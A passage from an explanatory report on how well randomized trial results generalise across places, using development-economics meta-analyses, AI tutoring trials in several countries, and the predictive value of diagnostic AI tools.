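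That share depends on the size of the trials as well as on how much the districts differ. Trials with a quarter as many students would have twice the standard error, and only 43% of the variation would be real, even though the districts differed just as much. A ministry should therefore look at τ as well as the share.

### How well development trials predict one another

Development economists have evaluated some kinds of programme often enough to estimate τ for them. Vivalt's *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us* used results from AidGrade, a non-profit she founded in 2012 to collect data from such studies. By the time of Vivalt (2019), *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, the collection held 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, 474 of them randomized. Vivalt grouped the results by programme and outcome, such as the effect of deworming on weight,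 and calculated how well each group would predict the effect in another similar study.

In the median group, the prediction had the right sign 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error was 2.15 times the size of the average effect. If AI tutors varied that much relative to their average, a tutor with an average effect of 0.20 SD would have a prediction interval from about −0.64 to 1.04 SD. By this standard, the τ of 0.15 in the example is optimistic.

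Other summaries of her work give somewhat different figures. *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that a typical result differs from the average of similar studies by almost 100%. If past studies of a programme average 0.5 SD, the next result is then as likely to fall outside the range from 0 to 1 SD as inside it. *Generalisability* (Collins) summarises Vivalt's 2020 article and gives a 61% chance of predicting the sign correctly and a typical error of 249%. All of these figures imply poor forecasts for a typical programme.

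Some programmes were much more predictable. Vivalt could expect to predict the sign of the effect correctly at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria, conditional cash transfers on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. In each case the programme acts almost directly on the outcome. An AI tutor affects test scores less directly, since students have to use it, understand it and remember what they learned.

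The cash-transfer results also show that the share of real variation can be high even when effects differ little between places. About 96% of the variation in enrolment effects was real, but the variance of the true effects was only 0.0010, so τ was about 0.03, too small to change the sign in most places.

Vivalt's figures probably overstate how much places differ, because programmes of the same kind also differ in design. She recorded features of programmes and samples, but the data were often too sparse to use, and the results were mixed where she could use them. Accounting for the single best-fitting feature cut the variance in deworming's effect on weight from 0.36 to 0.12 but did not reduce the variance for haemoglobin. Some of the reduction for weight may be luck, because she had only nine studies and picked the feature that fitted best. In her 2019 slides she calls the overall gain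 from such features modest, but in the published article of the same title, Vivalt (2020), she describes the reduction in variation as appreciable.

A ministry with only the Port Loko trial can learn little from its data about τ, or how much the effect of Guided Learning varies across districts. In a post about a revised version of her paper, Vivalt reports that when a type of programme had effects with larger standard deviations within studies, its effects also tended to vary more between studies, with a correlation of 0.54. The relationship was much noisier for individual studies.

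### Microcredit and the role of noise

Differences between trials can also look more important than they are. Researchers tested microcredit, or small loans to poor households, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. The programmes were broadly similar, but interest rates ranged from 12% a year in Ethiopia to 100% in Mexico, and some lenders opened branches in new communities while others lent to borderline applicants. The estimated effects also varied, and critics doubted that the trials supported any general conclusion.

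*Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) reanalysed the household data from all seven trials and found that about 60% of the observed variation in effects was sampling error. Its Bayesian hierarchical model treats each site's true effect as a draw from a common bell curve and estimates the curve's centre and width together. The model then moves each site's estimate towards the average, moving noisy estimates further.

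In the simplest version, an estimate with standard error *s* gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + *s*²), and the overall average gets the rest. In the tutor example, each trial's result would have a weight of 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0075), or 0.75. A district that reported a gain of 0.60 SD would get a revised estimate of 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.50 SD. The most precise microcredit trials mostly found effects near zero, so the model pulled the larger, noisier estimates toward zero.

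The average effects that remained were small, around 5% of the control group's average. In the earlier working paper, Meager estimated the gain in household business profit at about $7 per fortnight, compared with a control average of $95. Two of the six outcomes would have been statistically significant in a simpler analysis that assumed the same effect everywhere, but neither was significant once the model allowed for differences between sites.

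Meager concludes that the trials have "reasonable external validity", yet in Vivalt's data microfinance was among the least predictable programmes, and the sign of its effect could be predicted little better than by chance. Both findings can be true because when effects are close to zero everywhere, nobody can reliably predict whether the next one will be slightly positive or slightly negative, but a government can still predict that microcredit is unlikely to transform household incomes.

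Much of the real variation came from the 27% of households that already ran a business. Effects on these households were larger on average and varied more between sites. For households with no previous business, the effect on profit was precisely estimated and close to zero. Reweighting by business experience would therefore improve a forecast but not make it exact. Effects also tended to be smaller where interest rates were higher and loans were larger, though seven sites are too few to establish why.

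Meager's result weakens one part of Pritchett and Sandefur's case against relying on distant trials. Pritchett and Sandefur used the spread of the raw estimates to measure how much true effects differ between places, and Meager finds less genuine variation than they did. If 60% of the variance is noise, using all of it overstates the true variance by a factor of about 2.5, which makes a distant trial look less useful than it is. Results also differed little across the 16 sites in a Kenyan trial of an AI diagnostic aid, so low variation is possible for AI tools too.

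A hierarchical model can forecast effects only for places like those in the data. Meager calls this condition exchangeability. Before seeing the results, an analyst must have no reason to expect a larger effect at the new site than at the old ones. Reweighting requires a different condition. In the working paper, Meager limits the conclusions to places that could plausibly have hosted a microcredit trial, which excludes districts where no lender would open a branch.

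### AI tutor trials in four countries

The available AI tutor trials have produced sizeable gains and a sizeable loss. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested an after-school programme in Nigeria in which students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in Ghana used through WhatsApp. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutor in undergraduate courses at a large American public university. The table compares these three trials with the one in Port Loko.

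| | Nigeria | Ghana | Sierra Leone | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | First year of senior secondary school | About 1,000 in grades 3–9 | 1,763 in grades 7–8 | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Use of the tutor | After school for six weeks | Two extra half-hours a week for eight months | Half of mathematics lessons for eight weeks | Alongside courses for one semester |
| Comparison condition | No after-school sessions | Usual mathematics lessons only | Usual mathematics lessons | The same courses without the tutor |
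| Outcome | English test | Mathematics test | Mathematics test | Final grades |
| Effect | +0.23 SD | +0.37 SD | +0.26 SD | −0.37 SD |

The American trial took place at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the university had built the assistant and that Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add it to their classes. The subjects included English, mathematics and biology. Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in the university's online learning system by 0.90 SD. The estimated harm to grades was greater for first-generation students. The researchers suggest that the assistant may have displaced existing learning activities without improving performance.

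How predictable the effect would be in a fifth country depends almost entirely on whether the American trial, in Maryland, belongs in the same group as the three African trials. If all four effects are treated as draws from one distribution, their average is 0.12 SD and their standard deviation is 0.33, which would make the effect in a fifth country almost impossible to predict. Without the American trial, the average is 0.29 and the standard deviation is only 0.07. This standard deviation is smaller than the standard error of the Port Loko estimate alone, so the three African trials are consistent with no true variation.

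The differences between these results may well come from the programmes rather than the places. In Ghana and Nigeria, students with the tutor also got extra teaching time, so those estimates combine the effect of AI with the effect of more practice. Students in Port Loko used Gemini during lessons they would have had anyway, and undergraduates at Maryland could use the assistant in place of other course activities. The results might reverse if Ghana and Maryland swapped programmes.

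The studies also measured outcomes differently. Professors at Maryland knew whether their classes had the assistant, and each may grade differently, while the marking in Port Loko was blind. Even within one trial, the choice of test can change the result. The Nigerian gain was 0.23 SD in English but 0.31 SD on the whole assessment, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. Students who had spent six weeks with a chatbot would probably do well on those extra topics.

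Reporting effects in standard deviations (SD) does not fully solve this problem. The standard deviation is larger in a group that mixes strong and weak students than in a group of similar ones. If a tutor raises every student's score by five marks, the effect is 0.25 SD where the standard deviation is 20 marks and 0.50 SD where it is 10. Differences in age that alter the spread of scores can therefore change the reported effect even when every student learns the same amount.

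The four estimates also differ in how certain they are. Henkel and colleagues assigned 11 whole schools, so their result is less certain than it would be if they had assigned the thousand students individually. At Maryland, 30 professors taught the 2,379 students, which similarly limits the independent information in the trial.

Barshay contrasts the Maryland result with a more favourable study that Liu released in the same month. In Deer Valley, Arizona, 6,000 middle-school students had access to Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Students were not randomly assigned to Goblins, so the gap between +0.11 and −0.37 does not measure between-site variation either.

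The wider evidence has the same limitation. For the Stanford review published in November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) screened 868 new papers and found 32 with strong causal evidence. Of the 52 papers now in the evidence base, 42 examine tools for students. Only five of the new student studies took place in American schools, and most of the others involved university students. The March edition included no student studies from American schools. Science and computing were the most common academic subjects in the new papers, ahead of mathematics and literacy.

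A superintendent of an American school district thus has a handful of relevant experiments, each with its own tool and test. In one, adding an AI tutor to a middle-school mathematics platform significantly improved scores on practised material only when students had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. In another, high-school students learned neuroscience better from an interactive AI platform than from a digital textbook. Even if both findings are right, the experiments can't be used to estimate τ, because no two of them measure the same effect in different places. To estimate τ, researchers would have to run the same tutor with the same test at many sites.

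### Sites that adopt early

Even a good estimate of τ can mislead if the places that host trials differ from the places that don't. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studies this problem with unusually good data from Opower, a company that worked with electricity and gas utilities to send households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The utilities eventually ran 111 randomised trials of these reports, with 8.6 million households across the United States.

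Allcott used detailed household data from the first ten sites to predict the energy savings at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to the reports. Utilities also started with households that used a lot of energy and so had more to cut, then expanded to households that used less.

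This is direct evidence against the first premise. Allcott had ten randomized trials of nearly the same programme and adjusted for many household characteristics, yet the forecast was still biased. This could have happened even if each trial was accurate about its own site. Ten trials would also have given a narrow interval for the average effect among early adopters, which would have made people too confident about the effect on everyone else.

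The same thing could happen with AI tutors. Suppose that true effects across all districts follow a bell curve with an average of 0.20 SD and a τ of 0.15, but only the half with the larger effects agree to host trials. Those districts average 0.32 SD with a τ of 0.09, so the tutor appears more effective and more consistent than it is. The other half average 0.08 SD. More trials among willing districts would make the estimate of 0.32 more precise without revealing the problem.

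In reality, selection would be weaker than this, because districts don't know their effects in advance. Selection can also favor sites where effects are smaller. Researchers and charities often choose poor districts because the need is greatest there, and these districts may have unreliable electricity and internet connections. Guided Learning might work better in a well-connected city than it did in Port Loko. To judge the direction of selection, a ministry would need to know how the sites came to take part, including how many schools or districts declined and why.

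### Results that reach publication

Journals and researchers also select among results. A statistically significant finding is usually easier to publish than a null one, and this matters most when trials are small. Suppose a tutor's true effect is 0.10 SD and each trial has a standard error of 0.12, about as large as in Port Loko. An estimate must then exceed 0.235 SD to be significant, so every significant gain is more than twice the true effect. About 13% of such trials would produce a significant gain, and their average estimate would be about 0.30 SD, three times the true effect.

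This problem is much smaller in larger trials. With a standard error of 0.03, about nine in ten trials would show a significant gain, and the average gain among those trials would be 0.105 SD. Even if only significant results are published, most trials would be included, so the published average would stay close to the true one.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared two sets of trials of nudges, which are small changes to how people receive information or choices. One set came from academic journals. The other consisted of 126 trials run by two "Nudge Units", teams that test nudges for government agencies in the United States. The average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and by 1.4 points in the Nudge Units' trials.

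DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between these averages, or about 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication in journals, made worse by small trials. Differences in the nudges themselves explain most of the rest. The gap is therefore largely due to overstated effects in the academic literature, rather than to nudges losing their effect when governments use them.

Publication bias is more severe in some areas of research than in others. In a post republished by the World Economic Forum (2014), Vivalt reported "surprisingly little evidence of bias" in development studies, particularly in randomized trials. She had tested for selective publication and for running many analyses but reporting only the significant ones. Her finding is a reason not to assume that every published effect of an AI tool is three times too large.

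Some AI trials are nevertheless so small that there is a serious risk they will exaggerate effects. Several of the new studies that Walker and colleagues list had between 20 and 58 participants, including the neuroscience experiment, which had 58 students. If researchers assign 58 students individually to two equal groups and do not adjust for earlier scores, the standard error is about 0.26 SD, and only a gain above about 0.5 SD is significant. Adjusting for earlier scores would lower that threshold, but a significant result from a trial this small would still probably overstate a modest true effect.

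The review offers some reassurance on this point. It consists mostly of preprints, which researchers can post without a journal's approval, and many report no learning gain, including one study of 22 programmers and another of 50 student teachers. However, researchers can choose not to write up a disappointing trial, and companies test many versions of their products without publishing the results.

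### Developers and capable partners

Companies that build AI tools often help test them. Google DeepMind led the Port Loko collaboration, and Rising Academies, the school network that developed Rori, took part in the Ghanaian trial. A developer usually wants a favourable result and can influence which schools take part, how much help they get and which findings receive attention. A school network that already monitors its teachers and equipment may also get more from a tool than an ordinary public system would.

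A programme's effect may depend on which organization delivers it. In Vivalt's data, government-run programmes had effects about 0.08 SD smaller than others, and in her published article the difference remained after she controlled for sample size. If the same gap applied to AI tutors, an effect of 0.26 SD would fall to about 0.18 SD. But governments and charities may run different programmes for different people, so handing a particular tutor to a ministry would not necessarily reduce its effect by that amount.

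A capable partner can also make the measured effect smaller. If its ordinary lessons are already good, students in the control group learn more, which leaves less room for the tutor to improve results. The City Montessori schools in Fab AI's second trial may have both better equipment and stronger ordinary teaching than the schools in Port Loko. These differences could push the result in opposite directions, and we can't infer the net effect from the schools' reputation.

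A developer's involvement does not guarantee a positive finding either. Maryland built its own assistant, and its provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked Liu to study it before a planned release to all 40,000 students. Rice also co-wrote the paper, which reported evidence that the assistant had lowered grades.

A study's design is a better guide than its sponsor to whether its results will generalize. In Port Loko, registration and outside marking made it harder to present a null result as a success, but neither made the 12 schools typical. It is more useful for a ministry to know that each school had a field monitor and that the age rule removed most of the planned grade 7 classrooms, where the estimated effect was slightly negative. Both are reasons to expect a smaller average gain in ordinary schools, even if everyone involved in the trial acted in good faith.

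## What counts as the same AI tool

Two schools can buy an AI tutor with the same name and end up using different tools. A trial tests a version of the model together with its interface, the teachers' training, the scheduled lesson time and the people who keep students working. If any of these changes in the target setting, the tool is no longer the same, and the trial's results may not apply there.

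Let Y(1, *v*) be the score a student would get with bundle *v*. The premise requires only that the average of Y(1, *v*) be the same for the trial's bundle and the one the ministry will use, so the two can differ in some details. Moving a button on the screen may not change the average, but halving the lesson time probably will. Most trials compare a single bundle with ordinary teaching, so their results don't show which parts a school could change without affecting scores. A trial in Tennessee provides more detail than most because its researchers could see how often students used the AI.

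### The Khanmigo trial

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, launched Khanmigo in 2023 as one of the first AI tutors in American schools. Students type to it in a chat window beside their exercises, and it replies with hints and questions, not the answer. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report on two years of its use in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in what they believe is the largest and longest experiment on AI tutoring in public schools.

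The experiment covered 18 middle schools in the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software without an AI tutor. In total, 28 grades had the programme and 25 did not.

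The researchers measured progress with MAP, a mathematics test that the district gives three times a year. Being assigned to the programme raised scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year, with both years combined. The estimate was 0.02 SD for the first year and about 0.08 SD for the second, but that difference could be due to chance. The evidence for any gain is also fairly thin. The combined yearly estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the main estimate, for gains within a single term, has a *p*-value of 0.04 or 0.05 depending on the method.

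Students left the remedial sessions once their scores improved enough. Oreopoulos and Low kept these students in the analysis because dropping them would have removed many of those who gained most. By spring 2026, about 40% of the sample no longer attended. Assigned students spent roughly 60% of the second year in the programme, and dividing the effect of assignment by that share gives an effect of 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. This calculation assumes that students stopped benefiting when they left. If they kept some of the benefit, 0.14 SD is too high.

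The programme cost about $15 per student per year, because the district was already paying staff to run the sessions. Intensive human tutoring typically produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs several thousand dollars per student.

### How much of the gain came from the AI

The researchers matched 563 students' messages from the second year to their exercise records. Of these students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

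Most of the messages were short. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13% were replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer, and 9% were off-task, including requests for jokes. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The bare answers are hard to interpret, because a tutor that teaches by asking questions will get short replies even from attentive students.

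Oreopoulos and Low think the gain came mainly from structured practice. Assigned students practised on Khan Academy for about half an hour a week but chatted with its tutor, Khanmigo, infrequently. Students who mastered more skills per week also improved more on the test. The number of chats predicted progress only weakly, and not at all among students who had mastered equally many skills. However, if talking to Khanmigo helps students master skills, this last comparison would miss that benefit.

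The researchers also compared the gain per hour with what students get from Khan Academy without AI. In the second year, each hour of practice raised scores by 0.0079 SD. An earlier study of the platform without Khanmigo, which used the same test, found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used their practice time most efficiently. Khanmigo could explain why 0.0079 is well above the average, especially since weaker students usually gain less per hour. Oreopoulos and Low instead credit the supervised sessions. Their data are too imprecise to show which explanation is right, because the 95% interval around 0.0079 runs from almost zero to about 0.016.

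Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that access to Khanmigo did not improve performance beyond Khan Academy practice alone. But the trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so the claim rests on a comparison with outside, non-experimental estimates. Oreopoulos and Low say they can't rule out some contribution from the tutor, though their records show that students seldom used it.

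A district that wants to copy the whole programme has little need to know which part worked, but this matters much more to a district considering adding an AI chat window to its existing practice software. If practice produced the gain, the second district would be buying the part that contributed least. Some parts are also easier to copy than others. Khan Academy's software chooses exercises at each student's level in any school that adopts it, but a new district might not get the support that Hamilton County had from the research team.

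### The same platform with and without AI

To measure what an AI tutor adds, researchers have to vary the tutor and keep everything else the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the control group an identical interface with the AI features turned off. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues did this in Hamilton County with NUMI, a mathematics practice platform they had built for research.

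More than 6,000 students in 20 schools used NUMI for one class period in March 2026. The platform randomly decided whether each student had the AI tutor and whether the student had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Students without the tutor had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions. After a student's first mistake, NUMI's tutor automatically led her through the solution step by step, whereas students had to ask Khanmigo for help.

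Among students who had to get three correct answers in a row, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on the next attempt after a mistake. They also took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer, and so got through fewer questions. A week later, all students took a four-question test without AI. On the question that matched the first exercise they had practised, 40.2% of the tutor group answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of the other group. This difference is suggestive but could be due to chance (*p* = 0.065). The two groups did about equally well on the corresponding question from a topic they had not practised.

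The gain is small, but the treatment was small too. Among students with neither the tutor nor the three-in-a-row rule, practising the first exercise improved performance on the matching question by only about four percentage points. Adding the tutor made almost no difference to later scores when students could move on freely, and the rule alone did not raise them. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the rule motivates students to understand their mistakes and the tutor helps them do so. If they are right, a school that installed the same tutor but let students skip ahead would get a less effective tool.

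Even the speed of the website may have mattered. Heavy traffic slowed NUMI early in the week, and the tutor's effect on students' recovery from mistakes was larger on Thursday and Friday, when the site ran better. The researchers didn't assign days at random, so the later classes may have differed in other ways. But delays will disrupt a tutor that exchanges many messages with each student more than they disrupt a page of exercises, and a school with a poor connection would have them every day.

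Restrictions on what the model may do can also change its effect. Both Tennessee papers cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues on high-school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. When the researchers limited GPT-4 to tutor-like guidance, the harm disappeared, but students did no better on the exam than those who had never had AI. A buyer therefore can't tell whether to expect harm from a tutor just by knowing which model it runs on.

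### People who keep students working

In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tested the human part of the bundle. They gave elementary students in two school districts access to an AI reading tutor and asked sites to schedule at least two half-hour sessions a week. A lottery also assigned some students a human helper. In the first district, after-school programme staff helped 84 of 174 students. In the second, middle-school pupils helped 36 of 181 students during the school day.

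The helpers asked students how they were doing, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading. These conversations took up about half of each session, so students with a helper had only 15 minutes for the AI, while everyone else had 30.

Students with a helper still used the AI more, by about one minute a week in the first district, which is not quite statistically significant, and by 4.4 minutes in the second. They also read 71% more stories in the first district and 80% more in the second. These percentages are large mainly because students without a helper used the tool so little. In the first district 39% of them never opened it, and in the second 47%. Students without a helper averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, while the provider recommends 30.

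Reading scores did not improve in either district. This isn't surprising, because the extra use added up to about 22 minutes over the whole study in the first district and 98 minutes in the second. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval in the second district from a loss of about 0.41 SD to a gain of 0.15 SD. Because both groups had the AI tutor, these trials can show only what the helpers added, not whether the tutor itself works.

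Scheduled time is a poor guide to actual use. Hamilton County scheduled more than two hours of remedial mathematics a week, but students practised for about half an hour, partly because schools cancelled sessions for assemblies, tests and staff absences. In Port Loko, where every school had a monitor, classrooms used Gemini for more hours than the researchers had requested. A ministry that copied Port Loko's timetable without its monitors might see use closer to that in the reading trials.

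### From use to effect

The estimate of 0.38 SD for students who reached 12 hours in Port Loko came from dividing the effect of assignment by uptake. If a tool affects only those who use it, the same calculation in reverse shows how much depends on uptake:

effect of assignment = share of students who use the tool × effect on those users

The first row of the table is close to Port Loko's actual uptake of 69%. The other rows show what lower uptake would do if the effect on users stayed at 0.38 SD:

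| Share of students who use the tool | Effect of assignment |
|---|---|
| 68% | 0.26 SD |
| 40% | 0.15 SD |
| 20% | 0.08 SD |
| 5% | 0.02 SD |

At 20% uptake, a trial the size of Port Loko's would probably fail to detect the effect. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 SD requires a standard error of about 0.027, compared with 0.115 in Port Loko, which would take roughly 18 times as many classrooms. A second trial could therefore find no significant effect even if Guided Learning helped each user as much as before.

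The effect on users is likely to change as their number changes, so the table is not a forecast. The 0.38 SD figure describes students who used Gemini because a teacher brought it into their lesson. Where use is voluntary, the 20% who take it up will be a different group. In the reading trials, children who used the AI without a helper tended to have higher scores and were less likely to receive special education.

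Stronger students also gained more in Port Loko. Suppose the 20% who used the tool elsewhere all scored one standard deviation above the zero point of Port Loko's scale. If strong students were no more likely than others to reach 12 hours, the trial's estimates imply an effect of about 0.65 SD on these users, and the effect of assignment would be 0.13 SD instead of 0.08. But students who open Gemini alone miss the paired work and class discussion that were part of every lesson in Port Loko, which could make the effect on them smaller. The Port Loko data are not enough to calculate the net result.

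The formula is also misleading when the bundle contains other things that raise scores. If Oreopoulos and Low attributed the whole gain in Tennessee to conversations with Khanmigo, one extra chat a week would appear to raise scores by 0.04 SD over a year. They find this hard to believe and think the figure mostly reflects practice. The 0.38 SD in Port Loko may also include the effect of paired work, which accompanied every hour of Gemini use.

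Estimating an AI tool's effect from its heaviest users can be misleading, even when developers have detailed data on use. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) explains why its trial of Medly, an AI tutor for science exams in England, avoids this approach. The original evaluation had compared the control group with Medly students who answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions, and the apparent effect grew with each threshold. This does not show that more use would raise scores, because the students who answered the most questions may also have been the most motivated.

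### Updates during and after a trial

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 18 November 2025, during the Port Loko trial. About a third of all messages between students and Gemini date from the last three weeks of the trial. Students took only one test after the trial began, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from each model.

The weekly chat records in *Teaching with Gemini* suggest that the tutor's behaviour changed little after the model switch. In the week before the switch, 79% of Gemini's messages posed guiding questions and 1.3% gave direct solutions. In the first full week after it, the figures were 81% and 0.4%. The changes were much bigger in October, when the model stayed the same. Direct solutions fell from 7.0% of messages in the first week to 1.4% in the third, and the share of messages in conversations where students mainly wanted the solution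 fell from 25% to 3%. Students and teachers were probably learning to use the tool. These categories don't measure how clear or accurate the explanations were, so the newer model may still have taught better or worse.

Google's researchers allowed the update because they wanted students to have the latest version, as they would in any classroom. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats updates during a study as a threat to internal validity and recommends pinning the model (keeping one version throughout). Readers then know exactly which version the researchers tested, but schools may be using a different one by the time the study is published. Letting the model change is more realistic, but the result is an average over a mixture of versions that no other school will use in the same proportions.

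Researchers can't always choose which version of an AI tool they study. Developers of consumer health chatbots often update them without publishing enough detail for anyone to repeat a study, according to *Testing the Black Box* (2026). In a clinical trial, by contrast, researchers specify the version of a device as they would the dose of a drug.

Khanmigo's interface changed during its trial too. Students had to click an icon to open the chat until 29 January 2026, when Khan Academy made it open by default shortly after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo, whether or not they had made a mistake, or in how much they wrote once they started. They compared only before and after, so another change at the same time could have hidden a small effect. Still, the result suggests that students had been ignoring the tutor for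 reasons other than the extra click.

The programme's estimated effect on test scores was 0.021 SD in the term before the switch and 0.074 SD in the term after it, although assigned students practised for about the same number of hours in both. The increase is more likely due to chance than to the new default. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error. Students also did not write to Khanmigo more often after the switch.

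After the last sessions of the Hamilton County trial, Khan Academy introduced a broader redesign that activates Khanmigo throughout practice. *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms* (Carter, 2026) then announced visual aids and practice materials built with Gemini for the new school year. A district that signs up now will get features that no student in the trial used.

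If every update counted as a new tool, most evidence about AI would be out of date before publication. Harrison and colleagues call an AI tutor a "moving intervention" but argue that some parts change more slowly than others. Models and interfaces may change within months, while functions such as adaptive practice and feedback on mistakes last longer, and the teaching aim may last longer still. On this view, evidence about a tutor that marks written answers and explains errors remains relevant to a later version that does the same. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but one model may perform the same function much better than another, so researchers need to test the assumption by repeating trials with new versions.

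In the Medly trial, too, the bundle varied even though the software was the same. After four weeks, students with Medly scored 0.33 SD higher than students who revised on their own, although 31% of those who began the trial never took the final test. Teachers returned a survey about how they had used the tool for only six of the 39 teachers' trials. Four of the six had used it during lessons and two had set it as homework. The 0.33 SD is therefore an average over several ways of using Medly, and a school that picks one of them may get a larger or smaller effect.

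### Is an old result a lower bound?

AI models have improved so quickly that an old result can naturally seem like a minimum. By that reasoning, a tutor that raised scores with last year's model should raise them at least as much with this year's. The same would apply to the diagnostic aid in the Kenyan trial, which used GPT-4o.

The argument holds only if the newer model is at least as good at everything that affects the outcome, people use it as much and in the same way, and the rest of the bundle stays the same. Sometimes this is plausible. NUMI's tutor helped students recover from mistakes but took up their time, and Oreopoulos and colleagues expect that a more capable tutor could give the same instruction faster. Students would then have more time for later exercises.

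Even under these conditions, the minimum would be the old model's true effect, which researchers know only approximately. In Port Loko, the published estimate is 0.258 SD, but the 95% interval starts at 0.027 SD. A ministry that took 0.258 SD as the minimum for later versions of Gemini could see a much smaller effect than it expected, even if each version were better than the last.

A newer model may also behave differently in ways that matter for a particular task. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of several models as graders of essays. In all five comparisons, the newer version was measurably stricter or more lenient. Newer versions were not always more accurate. On a standard measure of scoring agreement, where 1 is perfect, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.11 lower than 4.5. The study tested grading rather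 than tutoring, but a tutor like Medly marks students' answers as part of its feedback. If an update made it more lenient, students might stop revising before they had understood the material.

Greater ability could also lead students to rely on the tool more, because they have less reason to check its work, and more reason to copy it, when it rarely makes arithmetic mistakes. The GPT-4 experiment shows that students can learn less when a capable model does the work for them. But it compared the same model with and without restrictions, so it is not direct evidence that newer models make the problem worse. In Port Loko, Gemini gave direct solutions no more often after the update than just before it. The risk probably depends largely on whether developers keep the restrictions in place as the model improves.

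In Hamilton County, the main obstacle was that students rarely used the tutor. Suppose that conversations with Khanmigo produced a quarter of the second-year gain of 0.084 SD, or 0.021 SD. A new model that made each conversation twice as effective would raise the total to only 0.105 SD. Doubling the time students spent on the programme would raise it to about 0.17 SD, if each extra hour helped as much as the earlier ones. A school in this position could gain more from protecting the daily session from cancellation than from a better model.

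Better models might increase use, which would make the effects of model quality and use harder to separate. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that students who ignore a text chat may respond to a tutor that speaks, draws figures or tracks how they are working, but they regard this as an open question. NUMI gives some reason for optimism, since about 42% of students with both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule typed at least one substantive mathematical message during a single class. But the tutor was new to them, and the trial was too short to show whether they would still be writing to it months later.

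## Local conditions and usual care: the case of diagnostic aids

The third premise requires that conditions in the target setting match those at the pilot sites, and that people without the tool receive the same care in both places. Diagnostic aids, which flag signs of disease in images or medical records, show how each requirement can fail. Developers usually report a tool's accuracy, but a hospital that buys it also needs to know how many alarms will be false, how many patients the tool can't assess, and how many of the cases it detects staff would have found anyway.

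### How common the disease is

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. A nurse looking at an alarm needs a third number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really are ill. It depends on prevalence, or how common the disease is among the people tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

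Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients are ill, 1,000 tests will flag 90 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of the positive results are correct. In a village clinic where 1% are ill, the same tool will flag 9 of the 10 ill patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only about 8% of its positive results are correct, and the clinic sends eleven healthy people to a specialist for every ill one.

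Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes, shows the same effect. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients after the system had screened about 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. For the most severe forms of the disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. But only 3.7% of patients with readable photographs had these forms, so the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that were correct) was 50.7%. For a broader category of sight-threatening disease, which 10.1% had, the positive predictive value was 67.9%, even though specificity was slightly lower. If only 1% of patients somewhere else had the most severe forms and the system were equally accurate there, only about 21% of its positive results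 for those forms would be correct.

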